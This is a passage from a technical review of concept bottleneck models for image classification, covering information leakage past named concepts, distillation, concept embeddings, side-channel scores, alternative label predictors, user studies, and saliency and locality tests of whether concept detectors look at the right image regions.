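With Perception Encoder, the strongest backbone, the gap is under one point when the concept scores come from SigLIP or CLIP, but about three points with the other two vision-language models. A better backbone raises accuracy, but the size of the gap depends more on which vision-language model supplies the scores. ImageNet100 is also a fairly easy task. Tapli and colleagues report 54.64% accuracy on Places365 with their best pair of models but give no probe result for comparison, so the gap on scenes may still be large.

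### How distillation helps

Distillation trains a student model to imitate all of a teacher's class probabilities, in addition to learning the correct answer. Here the teacher is the linear probe and the student is f. In its usual form, the extra loss for one image is

L_distil = T² Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for class j, after dividing all logits by a temperature T. The sum is zero when the two agree. The factor T² offsets the weaker gradients that a higher temperature produces.

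Suppose the probe gives a photograph logits of 4 for crow, 2 for raven and 0 for gull. At T = 1, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At T = 2, the value used for both datasets above, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The higher temperature gives the student a clearer signal that this crow looks more like a raven than a gull, information the class label doesn't contain. The full objective adds this loss to the ordinary label loss and a penalty that keeps most of f's weights small or zero.

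The concept predictor is fixed at this stage, so distillation can only improve how f uses the scores. It can't add information that the scores lack, which may explain why most of the gap remains.

### Widening the bottleneck

Another approach is to let more information through. A concept embedding model, the design that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced, represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. For every concept i, the network computes two vectors from the image, cᵢ⁺ for "present" and cᵢ⁻ for "absent". A small layer reads both and estimates the probability pᵢ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

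cᵢ = pᵢ cᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) cᵢ⁻

In the crow example, "red belly" had a probability of 0.7. If its two vectors are (1.0, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.2), the mixture is (0.52, 0.34). A birdwatcher who marks the red belly as absent sets the probability to 0, so f receives (−0.6, 0.2). To prepare f for such changes, training replaces each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time.

The bird models used vectors of 16 numbers, so the bottleneck held 1,792 numbers instead of 112. On the three artificial tasks, the embedding models came within half a point of the network without a bottleneck. The next table compares them on photographs, along with a hybrid model that keeps one number per concept and adds enough unnamed units to make the bottleneck equally wide. The CelebA task has 256 classes defined by eight facial attributes, but only six of those attributes serve as concepts.

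| Task | No bottleneck | Soft concepts | Hybrid | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 73.4% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |

The embedding models were more accurate than the unconstrained network on both datasets, so concept labels can improve training as well as restrict the model. Correcting concepts also improved the embedding models' accuracy, but had little effect on the hybrid models' accuracy. The hybrid's f can make its prediction from the unnamed units without using the corrected ones.

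Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that the design no longer has to trade accuracy against interpretability. This conclusion depends on whether a vector is as interpretable as the concept it represents. In one test, a bird model trained on only 28 concepts produced vectors from which a linear classifier predicted the other 84 with 94.3% accuracy, though always answering "absent" would score about 90%. They treat this as a sign of good representations, but it also means that the vectors probably contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. The vectors for "white wings" also clustered by species, so this one concept gave f some information about the bird's species.

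In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, Sawada and Nakamura (2022) trained unnamed units alongside the 112 bird concepts. The share of misclassified birds fell from 19.9% to 18.3% with 16 extra units and to 17.7% with 144, which is close to that of Koh and colleagues' standard network. A separate network also uses the image to set the weight of every concept, so two birds with identical concept values can get different species scores. The number of extra units therefore understates how much information bypasses the concepts.

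### What a side channel costs in interpretability

Unnamed units, image-dependent weights and concept embeddings are all side channels, as Debot and Marra (2025) use the term in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. The hybrid version of post-hoc models has a simpler side channel, which adds a single number computed from the image to the label score that the concepts produce.

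To measure how much a model depends on its side channel, Debot and Marra run it twice on each input. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace the side channel's output with a value that is the same for every input, so only the concepts can distinguish one image from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree:

SIS = (1/N) Σₓ 1[yₓ = ȳₓ]

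Here yₓ is the normal prediction for input x, ȳₓ is the prediction without the side channel, and 1[·] is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. If disabling the side channel changes 300 of 1,000 predictions, the score is 0.7. With 1,000 test images, the true score is within about four percentage points of the measured score, with 95% confidence.

A high completeness score doesn't guarantee a high SIS. Suppose the concepts determine the label, so completeness is 1. The model still doesn't use the concepts if f gives weight only to one side-channel unit that encodes the label.

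Debot and Marra tested five designs on CelebA and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digit task with a flexible f, where the concepts identify both digits and the side channel is unnecessary. The low scores may somewhat exaggerate dependence on the side channel, because for these models Debot and Marra generally replaced its output with the average, a value that f may never have received in training.

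They also added a training penalty for differences between the two kinds of prediction. On the digit task, models with a flexible f then reached high accuracy while barely using the side channel. Models with a linear f were accurate only when they relied on the side channel, because adding digits is not a linear function of the concepts. The side channel compensated for a label predictor that was too simple, not for information missing from the concepts.

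On CelebA, the penalty lowered the accuracy of the best linear model only from 84.94% to 84.75%. It also shifted many of the largest weights for predicting "young" from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair". Much of the dependence on the side channel had therefore been unnecessary.

### Does high accuracy mean that the model uses its concepts?

A model without a side channel can also bypass the meaning of its concepts. Suppose that g and f are both linear, as in Label-free CBM. The backbone turns an image into d features z, a matrix W_c turns these into K concept scores, and a matrix W_f turns the scores into class scores:

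W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z = Wz

The product W is a linear probe. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. A small example shows how it makes the names irrelevant. Suppose the best probe for "crow" computes 3z₁ + z₂, and the model has two concepts with the scores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Then f can give the first a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1:

2(z₁ + z₂) + 1(z₁ − z₂) = 3z₁ + z₂

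The result is exactly the probe's score, whether the concepts are called "black wing" and "thick beak" or anything else. With only the first concept, f could produce only multiples of z₁ + z₂, so the bottleneck would restrict the model.

f can reproduce any probe W* if W_c has rank d, meaning that its rows cover d independent directions. This requires at least d concepts. Setting W_f = W* W_c⁺, where W_c⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_c, then reproduces the probe because W_c⁺W_c is the identity matrix. If the features vary in only m independent directions, W_c only has to keep those directions distinct, which requires at least m concepts. Otherwise, f can reproduce only the probes whose rows are combinations of the rows of W_c.

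The concept list for ImageNet100 has 4,751 entries, more than the 2,048 features ResNet-50 produces, so the number of concepts doesn't limit which probes the model can reproduce. The bird list has 370 concepts for the 512 features of ResNet-18, too few to reproduce every possible probe. Tapli and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they call the concept layer of linear models redundant whatever the concept set. A penalty that keeps W_f sparse also makes it harder for training to find the solution that copies the probe.

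Tapli and colleagues replaced the ImageNet100 concepts with 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "hboxpfschan". The linear model still exceeded 85% accuracy, and it also did so with a list of terms from Roman law.

### Does a non-linear layer solve the problem?

The remedy is to put a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, between two linear layers inside g, so that their matrices can no longer merge into one. With this change, replacing the real concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points.

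Without distillation, accuracy fell from 87.96% for the linear model to 82.27% for the non-linear one, so the ReLU accounts for 5.7 points of the 9.0-point gap between the non-linear model and the probe. The linear model's smaller gap is not evidence that using good concepts sacrifices little accuracy, because random strings used as concepts would have closed the gap too.

The 25-point drop shows that the concept list now matters, but leakage continues. The distilled model is about 85% accurate with real concepts, so it is still roughly 60% accurate with random strings, whereas guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. Its concept scores must therefore contain a great deal of information that the strings don't describe.

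This may be because CBM-Suite's training targets are linear functions of the vision-language model's image vector e. The target for each concept is the similarity between e and the model's vector for the concept's phrase. If E is the matrix of phrase vectors, a perfectly trained g outputs Ee, apart from rescaling. The class scores are then W_f Ee, which is a linear probe on e. Since e usually has about a thousand dimensions or fewer, several thousand phrases can easily span them all. The ReLU therefore prevents a collapse into a linear probe on the backbone's features, but not into a linear probe on e.

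This would also explain why the gap depends so heavily on whether SigLIP or SAIL supplies the scores. Random strings probably do worse because their vectors are much alike, so small errors in g obscure the differences that f would need. This similarity makes the collapse harder but does not rule it out. Tapli and colleagues say that researchers still need to investigate leakage in the distilled models.

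CBM-Suite includes a check of the concept list that can be run before training. For each image, it turns the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and calculates their entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out. With SAIL on ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for the real concepts and 4.57 for random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61. With CLIP on the birds, however, it was 4.42 for Roman law and 4.46 for the human-made bird attributes, so the wrong list scored better. A developer would have to test the check on a list known to be irrelevant before relying on it.

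### Accurate models with unfaithful concepts

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that non-linearity alone can't guarantee meaningful concepts. They assume that the features vary in m independent directions and that g multiplies them by a random matrix, then applies an invertible function such as tanh. With at least m of these random concepts, a flexible f can undo the function, recover the original features and predict exactly what the unconstrained classifier would. The proof doesn't directly cover CBM-Suite, which uses a ReLU and a linear f. If the features lie on a curved surface instead, the number of random concepts needed to preserve its shape grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d.

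Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 100 kinds of object, support this. Accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the model without a bottleneck. Models with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than models of the same size with random concepts.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then used artificial images, each showing one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, so they knew the true concepts and the exact rule linking them to the 36 classes. They compared each model's learned f with one that applied the correct rule, since a faithful g should work with both.

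| How g learned the concepts | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, learned f | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Task accuracy with the learned f was perfect throughout, even when the correct rule barely beat guessing (3%), because f had adapted to whatever g produced. The 85% concept accuracy in the last row is also misleading. Each object has only a few of the concepts, so accuracy stayed high even though Grounding DINO missed many that were present. The detector did badly on the artificial scenes of Shapes3d but well on the bird photographs, so the 4% isn't typical.

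One of the two causes of failure illustrated in the table is a change of images. A g that learned "striped" from photographs of fabric may not recognise stripes on a small drawn triangle. To estimate this risk, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart from their backbone features. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less likely the concepts are to transfer. This estimate needs no concept labels for the new task, and across pairs of their four image sets it correlated above 0.9 with the actual rise in concept errors.

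The other cause is systematic labelling error. For a linear g, errors that are uncorrelated with every backbone feature do no harm on average, which is why 25% random errors had so little effect. Park and colleagues found random errors far more damaging on the birds, but many bird concepts are rare, and a large network can memorise individual mistakes. If a labeller marks a boat in every image that contains water, its errors are correlated with the features for water, and g learns to predict "boat" from water. More images labelled in the same way would reinforce the mistake.

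## What kind of model should turn concepts into a label?

Most concept bottleneck models use a linear label predictor f. Of the 108 models in the table in Knab and colleagues' survey, 71 have a linear f and 16 use only a multilayer network. The rest use logical rules, graph networks, language models or less common designs.

A linear f is popular because a person can check its arithmetic, as in the crow example, but its weights are easy to misread. When a model classifies species, only the differences between the species' weights for each concept affect which one scores highest. If "black wing" has a weight of +3 for both crow and raven, it adds the same amount to both scores and has no effect on the choice between them.

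Weights can also be arbitrary when concepts occur together. If birds have black wings exactly when they have black backs, weights of 3 and 0 on those two concepts give the same predictions for the label "crow" as 1.5 and 1.5, or 10 and −7. Someone reading the last pair would wrongly conclude that a black back is evidence against a crow.

### Fewer concepts per class

Developers often train f with an elastic-net penalty, which Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, list among the ways to keep a bottleneck compact. It adds this sum over all the weights w to the label loss:

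λ Σ [α|w| + (1 − α)w²/2]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its two terms. The term with |w| makes many weights exactly zero. Moving a weight from 0 to a small value ε adds about λαε to the penalty, so the weight stays at 0 unless the move lowers the label loss by more than that. The squared term adds almost nothing near zero, so on its own it shrinks weights without removing them. It also helps with concepts that occur together, because it favors splitting the weight evenly between them. The squares add up to 9 for weights of 3 and 0, but to only 4.5 for weights of 1.5 and 1.5.

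*VLG-CBM* (2024), the paper by Srivastava and colleagues on labelling concepts with an object detector, measures how many concepts a model uses by its number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the number of nonzero weights in f divided by the number of classes. A bird model with 200 species and 1,000 nonzero weights has an NEC of 5. Comparing models at the same NEC is fairer because a linear f with enough concepts can be accurate even when the concepts are random strings. The paper therefore reports accuracy at an NEC of 5 and accuracy averaged over several NEC values.

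Its own method outperformed earlier automated ones by the widest margins when the NEC was small, so the earlier methods lost more accuracy as the number of concepts per class fell. This may be because part of their accuracy came from combining many loosely related scores, and a class score built from five concepts can vary in only five directions of the feature space. Even with good concepts, gaining the last few points of accuracy can require many more of them, as it did for AnyBottle on skin lesions.

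A low NEC doesn't rule out leakage. The x-ray models leaked heavily even with a single concept. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports that leakage remains in VLG-CBM because its labelling step depends on the image's class, so a concept's labels can reveal the class. The NEC is also an average, so a few classes may use far more concepts than that.

Another approach limits how many concepts are active in each image instead of how many nonzero weights f has. A class may have nonzero weights for 30 concepts, but if only four of them are active in a photograph, the explanation for that photograph has four terms. Knab and colleagues found few systematic comparisons of the two approaches and consider their relative advantages unclear.

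### What a linear predictor cannot express

The linear models did little better than guessing on the XOR task, where the label is true if exactly one of the concepts A and B is present. A linear f computes b + w_A·A + w_B·B and outputs "true" if the result is positive. It has to meet four conditions to be right in all four cases.

| A | B | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | False | b < 0 |
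| 1 | 1 | False | b + w_A + w_B < 0 |
| 1 | 0 | True | b + w_A > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | True | b + w_B > 0 |

Adding the first two conditions gives 2b + w_A + w_B < 0, and adding the last two gives 2b + w_A + w_B > 0. No weights can satisfy both, however much training data there is.

A small multilayer network can solve the problem with two hidden units, max(0, A − B) and max(0, B − A). Their sum minus 0.5 is +0.5 when the concepts differ and −0.5 when they match. But whether A raises or lowers the score now depends on B. In a network with dozens of hidden units, a person can't easily work out these dependencies from the weights.

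A developer can also keep f linear and add a concept for "A and B are both present". The score A + B − 2(A and B) − 0.5 then gives the right answer in every case. This works if an expert knows which combinations matter, but the 112 bird concepts form 6,216 pairs.

### Why corrections can help less with a linear predictor

Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f of their knee x-ray models with a single linear layer. Task accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the simpler f was good enough. But correcting the concepts then improved the predictions less than it had with the three-layer f. This also happened with independent training, where f learns from true concepts, so a mismatch between predicted and true concepts can't be the whole explanation. Koh and colleagues called the result surprising and said the reason was unclear.

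One plausible explanation is that errors in the concept predictor g make the weakness of a linear f hard to see until someone corrects them. Suppose a knee's grade is 2 if it has bone spurs, a narrowed joint space or both, and 0 otherwise. Each finding is present in half the knees, independently of the other. With independent training, the best linear f predicts 0.5 plus 1 for each finding, which is wrong by 0.5 for every knee. A non-linear f can learn the rule exactly. If g gets each finding right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated, the root-mean-square errors in the predicted grade are as follows.

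| | Linear f | Non-linear f |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| After correcting both findings | 0.50 | 0 |

The linear f is slightly better before the corrections and much worse after them. The real x-ray data may produce a similar effect. Many zeros in the concept labels mean that no radiologist scored the knee, which happened mostly at low grades. A three-layer f can treat a row of zeros as a special case, while a linear f has to fit scored and unscored knees with the same weights. Training both kinds of f on true concepts and comparing their errors on new x-rays would test this explanation and show whether a linear f is likely to limit the benefit of corrections.

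### Decision trees and hierarchies

A decision tree can represent the "exactly one" rule with two checks per example, first A and then B. If A is present, the label is true when B is absent, and if A is absent, the label is true when B is present. A soft decision tree follows both branches and weights them by probability. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B has a probability of 0.2, the label's probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

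In 2024, Rodríguez and colleagues replaced the usual f, the model that turns concepts into a label, with a soft tree. Wang and Paschke point out that every branch point in this tree receives all the concepts and that every leaf contributes to the prediction. A user who reads only the most likely path therefore sees only part of the calculation.

The Concept Flow Model uses a tree whose leaves are the classes, and each branching point has its own short list of concepts. The tree is built by averaging CLIP's image vectors for each class and repeatedly merging the closest groups. A language model proposes concepts, and a sparse regression selects the most useful ones for each branching point. A linear layer then turns the scores for those concepts into a probability for each branch.

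The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned correction for that class. If a photograph has a 0.95 probability of going to "bird", then 0.8 to "perching bird" and 0.7 to "crow", the product is 0.53. An early mistake is hard to undo because if the first step gives "bird" only 0.1, the product for "crow" can't exceed 0.1, even if the beak looks just like a crow's.

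Wang and Paschke report that these models are as accurate as ordinary ones with the same total number of concepts, and that they gain less accuracy from random concepts. The explanations can still be long, although a user can read them one step at a time. A balanced tree that splits 200 classes in two at each step has about eight steps per path, so five concepts per step would mean about 40 for one prediction.

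### Logical rules

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a new rule for every input. Like a concept embedding model, it represents each concept by a vector, but it uses the vectors only to build the rule. It then evaluates the rule on the concepts' truth values.

In the crow example, the rule might be "black wing and not red belly". The probabilities were 0.9 for black wing and 0.7 for red belly, so "not red belly" has a value of 0.3. If "and" takes the smaller of the two values, the rule gives 0.3. Once a birdwatcher marks the red belly as absent, the same rule gives 0.9.

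*CLMN* (2025) applies a similar method to text. For each concept and class, one small network estimates whether the concept matters, and another estimates whether its presence or absence counts as evidence. The paper argues that a classifier based on these rules alone would perform badly because it wouldn't make full use of the text's features.

When a model generates a separate rule for each input, two birds with identical concept values can get different rules because their vectors differ. The vectors can therefore pass on information about the species through the choice of rule, even though the rule mentions only named concepts. A reader may be able to understand the rule but not see why the bird got that rule.

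*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024) restricts the choice to a fixed set of rules that the model learns during training. For each input, the model selects one rule and evaluates it on the predicted concepts. For the "exactly one" task, the set could contain "A and not B" and "B and not A". If both concepts are present, both rules are false, so an auditor can prove that the model will never answer "true". If only A is present, the answer depends on which rule the model selects, so the auditor can't predict it from the rules alone.

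Logical rules can be harder to read if a linear layer combines them. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, trained models to predict whether X had won from a final tic-tac-toe board. Their network, which uses only logical operations, recovered the winning lines exactly. An earlier network with a linear output layer spread the same knowledge across many partial rules. Tic-tac-toe has exact inputs and a simple answer, so this is an easier test than predicting labels from uncertain concepts in a photograph.

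### Prototypes

Zhang and colleagues give each class a prototype, a list of the concepts a typical member should have. The model picks the class whose prototype is closest to the predicted concepts. If the crow prototype is "black wing, no red belly, thick beak", the bird in the crow example differs from it by 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, for a total distance of 1.0. Most of the distance comes from the red belly, so a user can see which concept to check.

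The distance also measures uncertainty. The developer measures how far held-out images are from the prototypes of their own classes and finds the distance that covers, say, 90% of them. For a new image, the model lists every class whose prototype is within that distance. If the new images resemble the held-out ones, the list will contain the right class at least 90% of the time on average. An unusual image may be too far from every prototype. The list is then empty, and a person can classify the image.

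Zhang and colleagues' finished classifier is linear, although they motivate the design partly by arguing that logistic regression, also a linear method, can't capture complex interactions between concepts. The gap for a concept with value c is 1 − c if the prototype includes the concept and c if it doesn't, so the total distance is a weighted sum with weights of −1 and +1. The classifier therefore can't represent the "exactly one" rule either. Its advantage over ordinary linear weights is that each class has a simple checklist.

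### Choquet integrals

Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, address a problem with CLIP's concept scores, which is that related concepts rise and fall together. CLIP may give "tail" a high score for a photograph that shows only a cat's face. Their model merges such concepts into a few groups, called nodes, and predicts the class from the nodes. Each node calculates a Choquet integral, a kind of average that also takes pairs of inputs into account:

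C(u) = Σ aⱼuⱼ + Σ [bⱼₗ min(uⱼ, uₗ) + dⱼₗ max(uⱼ, uₗ)]

Here uⱼ is the score of concept j, and the second sum covers every pair of concepts. The weights a, b and d are nonnegative and add up to 1. The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, while the maximum is high if either is.

Suppose "ear" scores 0.9 and "muzzle" scores 0.3. With weights of 0.2 on each concept, 0.5 on the minimum and 0.1 on the maximum, the node's value is 0.18 + 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.48. If both concepts scored 0.6, the value would be 0.6. The average score is 0.6 in both cases, but the node gives a higher value when the two scores agree.

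Kazmierczak and colleagues compared their model with a linear post-hoc bottleneck model, limiting both to eight nodes.

| Task | Linear model | CHOQOLATE |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, dogs and cars | 96.7% | 95.1% |
| Architectural styles | 58.1% | 68.9% |
| Types of location | 53.5% | 64.2% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 18.6% | 34.2% |

The eight-node limit makes this a poor guide to how the model would compare with an ordinary linear f, which connects every concept directly to every class. The bird result is also uncertain, because CHOQOLATE scores 54.6% on all 200 species in another test in the same paper.

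Requiring positive weights that add up to 1 seems to have contributed more to the accuracy gain than the pairwise terms did. On the location task, adding pairwise terms to a model with this constraint left accuracy practically unchanged. Removing the constraint while keeping the pairwise terms lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 56.9%.

The same constraint means a node can't use a concept's absence as evidence. If every concept scores 0, every class also scores 0, so they all tie. The number of weights also grows quickly with the number of concepts, and each node needs 51,076 weights for the 226 concepts in the bird test. The advantage is that a developer can delete a concept cleanly after training. In a task where the background usually matched the type of bird, deleting the background concepts raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 46.5% to 68.3%, though results varied widely between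 runs.

### Do people make better decisions with these explanations?

Bogani and colleagues tested a linear f with six concepts in two online experiments, with 705 participants after exclusions. They chose six because earlier research suggested that people find long lists of concepts impractical. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people told two sparrow species apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

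Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. Some had no help, some saw only the model's label, some also saw its concepts, and some could change the concepts and see the label update. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
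| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, people who saw concepts did significantly better than people with no help, but not significantly better overall than people who saw only the label. Accepting the model's answer every time would have given 80% accuracy, and the best groups were only three points above that.

Seeing the model's concepts helped email readers notice its mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This benefit would probably matter less in everyday use, because the email model was wrong on only 7.7% of its original test set, compared with 20% of the items in the experiment.

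People were more likely to edit wrong concepts than correct ones. In the sparrow experiment, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, where concepts are more subjective, the figures were 22% and 9%. Sparrow answers were right 88% of the time when people made at least one edit and 79% of the time when they made none. On emails, editing made no significant difference.

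About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy in the editable sparrow group to 86%, and the difference from the 79% with labels only is barely significant (p = 0.049). This comparison is weaker than the main one because assignment to the groups is no longer fully random, and people who choose to edit may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues respond that excluding the same kind of participant from the email experiment produced no such gain, so carefulness probably isn't the whole explanation.

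People who could edit concepts were more confident about the sparrows than people with no help, but overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the kinds of support. In both experiments, people who edited concepts were less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a novice than the label-only group was. Seeing its mistakes may have made them more sceptical, which is useful if it leads them to check its answers. Bogani and colleagues tested only choices between two classes, and a task with 200 species would need far more concepts than the six their participants read.

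## Do concept predictors look at the right evidence?

Training doesn't guarantee that a model found a black wing in the photograph when its explanation includes "black wing", although a person reading the explanation will assume it did. The concept loss depends only on whether the concept predictor g gives the right answer. As Sinha and Zhang (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, nothing in this loss ties a concept to a particular area of the image.

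### Why high concept accuracy isn't enough

If the training birds with black wings are exactly the ones with thick beaks, a "black wing" detector that uses only the beak makes no mistakes in training.

| Photograph | Black wing | Thick beak | Answer of a "black wing" detector that uses the beak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow, in training | Yes | Yes | Yes (right) |
| Tern, in training | No | No | No (right) |
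| New bird with a pale wing | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) |
| New bird with a slender beak | Yes | No | No (wrong) |

A detector that uses the wing has the same concept loss on the two training birds as the other detector, so training doesn't favor it. Testing on photographs of the same species can't distinguish the two detectors either.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) show in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* how weaker clues add up. Suppose a model already knows some other concepts, and s of their values are clues to the concept in question. Each clue appears in at least a share β of the images, and when it appears, it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. A predictor that uses only these clues can then keep its error below

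α + (1 − β)^s

The second term is the chance that no clue appears, if the clues appear independently. With ten clues that each appear in 30% of images and are right 98% of the time, the bound is 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the detector would be about 95% accurate without using the part it is meant to detect.

Using context this way isn't obviously a fault, since a birdwatcher who sees only a crow's head can sensibly infer that the wing is black. Raman and colleagues argue that such a prediction no longer explains anything, because it reports what usually accompanies the visible features rather than what the image shows. Saralajew and colleagues add that corrections also become less effective, because the "curved beak" score follows the bird's general appearance and the label predictor f has learned to treat that score as evidence about the species.

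This problem is separate from leakage, because even a hard concept, which passes on only a 0 or 1, can be predicted correctly from the wrong part of the bird.

### Saliency maps of bird concepts

A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on a chosen output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image x′ to the photograph x. For concept j, pixel i gets the score

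(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂gⱼ(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

A third method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph.

Margeloiu and colleagues applied all three methods to models trained on the bird dataset (CUB), using training photographs on which both the joint and the independent model predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", they averaged the maps for solid, spotted and striped wings, and the averaged map covered the whole bird in both models. For "leg colour", no method highlighted the leg. Independent training, which keeps label errors away from g, therefore didn't make the concept predictor use the named part.

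In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) extended the experiment. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output's value backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. They tested independent training, sequential training, and joint training with and without a sigmoid. Under every scheme, relevance spread over most of the bird and was often strongest at the eyes. In one photograph, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had nearly identical predicted values and similar relevance maps, which suggests that the same features produced both predictions.

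The training scheme did affect which concepts f used. With independent training, and with joint training that included a sigmoid, only concepts predicted as present counted in favour of the chosen species. In the other two models, absent concepts often counted in its favour and present ones against it.

Furby and colleagues also measured the distance from each map's highest point to the marked position of the named part. The average was around 100 pixels with LRP, in images 299 pixels wide, and about a third greater for most parts with Integrated Gradients on the same model. The maps must therefore depend partly on the method used to draw them. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models, and Raman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such methods are fragile.

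### Playing cards with known positions

Furby and colleagues (2024) used their images of three-card poker hands, in which every concept present is a visible card in a known location. In one version, the cards are drawn at random from all 52. Another balances the hand ranks, so some cards appear together more often than others. The third imitates CUB's species-wide labels by using the same three cards for every hand of a given rank.

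| Label | Cards in every image |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥, 3♥, 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣, 4♦, 4♠ |
| Straight | 3♥, 4♣, 5♦ |
| Flush | 4♦, 6♦, 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣, 5♦, 10♥ |
| High card | 4♠, 5♦, 10♥ |

The two and four of hearts appear only together, as do the six and nine of diamonds, so a network cannot learn from the labels in this version which card in each pair is which.

Average concept accuracy was above 99.9% in all three versions and highest, at 99.99%, with the fixed hands. In the saliency maps for the first two versions, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the correct card. An ordinary network trained without concept labels had 30% to 40%, roughly what an even split among three cards would give. With the fixed hands, most concepts had a low share on the correct card.

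The four of clubs and the four of spades were exceptions. Each appears in two hands that have no other card in common, so the card itself is the simplest clue. The same is true of the three of hearts and the four of diamonds, which weren't among the successes, so appearing with different cards helps but isn't enough. The five of clubs also had a high share, but this is misleading because the detectors for the five of diamonds and ten of hearts relied on its pixels too.

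These results partly answer the objection to saliency maps. When the data allowed a network to learn to rely on the right card, LRP produced maps confined to that card, so the diffuse maps on CUB are probably not just an artefact of the method. The comparison isn't conclusive, however, because photographs of birds are harder to analyse than flat images of cards.

Furby and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern on chest x-rays (CheXpert), where radiologists had outlined the findings. Models trained on each x-ray's own labels produced distinct maps for different findings, and most of the examples shown overlapped the outlines. But even the best-placed concept had under 40% of its positive relevance inside the outlines. They then trained models on x-rays that all shared one combination of three, four or five findings. These models highlighted similar areas for every finding,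 though some of the difference may come from the smaller datasets, which ranged from 636 to 44,974 x-rays.

### Changing the image outside the named part

Raman and colleagues tested concept predictors by altering images. If a predictor for wing colour uses only the wing, altering the rest of the image should not change its output. They call this property locality.

Their first test searches for the pixel changes outside a concept's region that most alter the prediction for that concept. They ran it on artificial images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so the data contained no shortcuts, and the trained models were perfectly accurate. The search still moved the concept predictions by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth affected the size of these shifts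 more than the number of parameters or the area of the image from which each unit could receive input.

This is a worst case, and the altered images may not resemble any the model would be given in practice. The second test uses only real examples. It measures the largest difference in the model's predictions for a concept between images with the same true value for that concept. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made the predictions more stable, which is consistent with the playing card results.

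The third test masks part of the image in black. The table shows how much a concept's prediction changes on average when the mask covers that concept's own region and when it covers another concept's region. COCO consists of photographs of everyday scenes, and its ten concepts are objects such as bowls.

| Images and model | Own region masked | Other region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes, standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
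| Artificial shapes, concept embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds (CUB), standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds (CUB), Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds (CUB), concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, concept embeddings | 0.024 | 0.020 |

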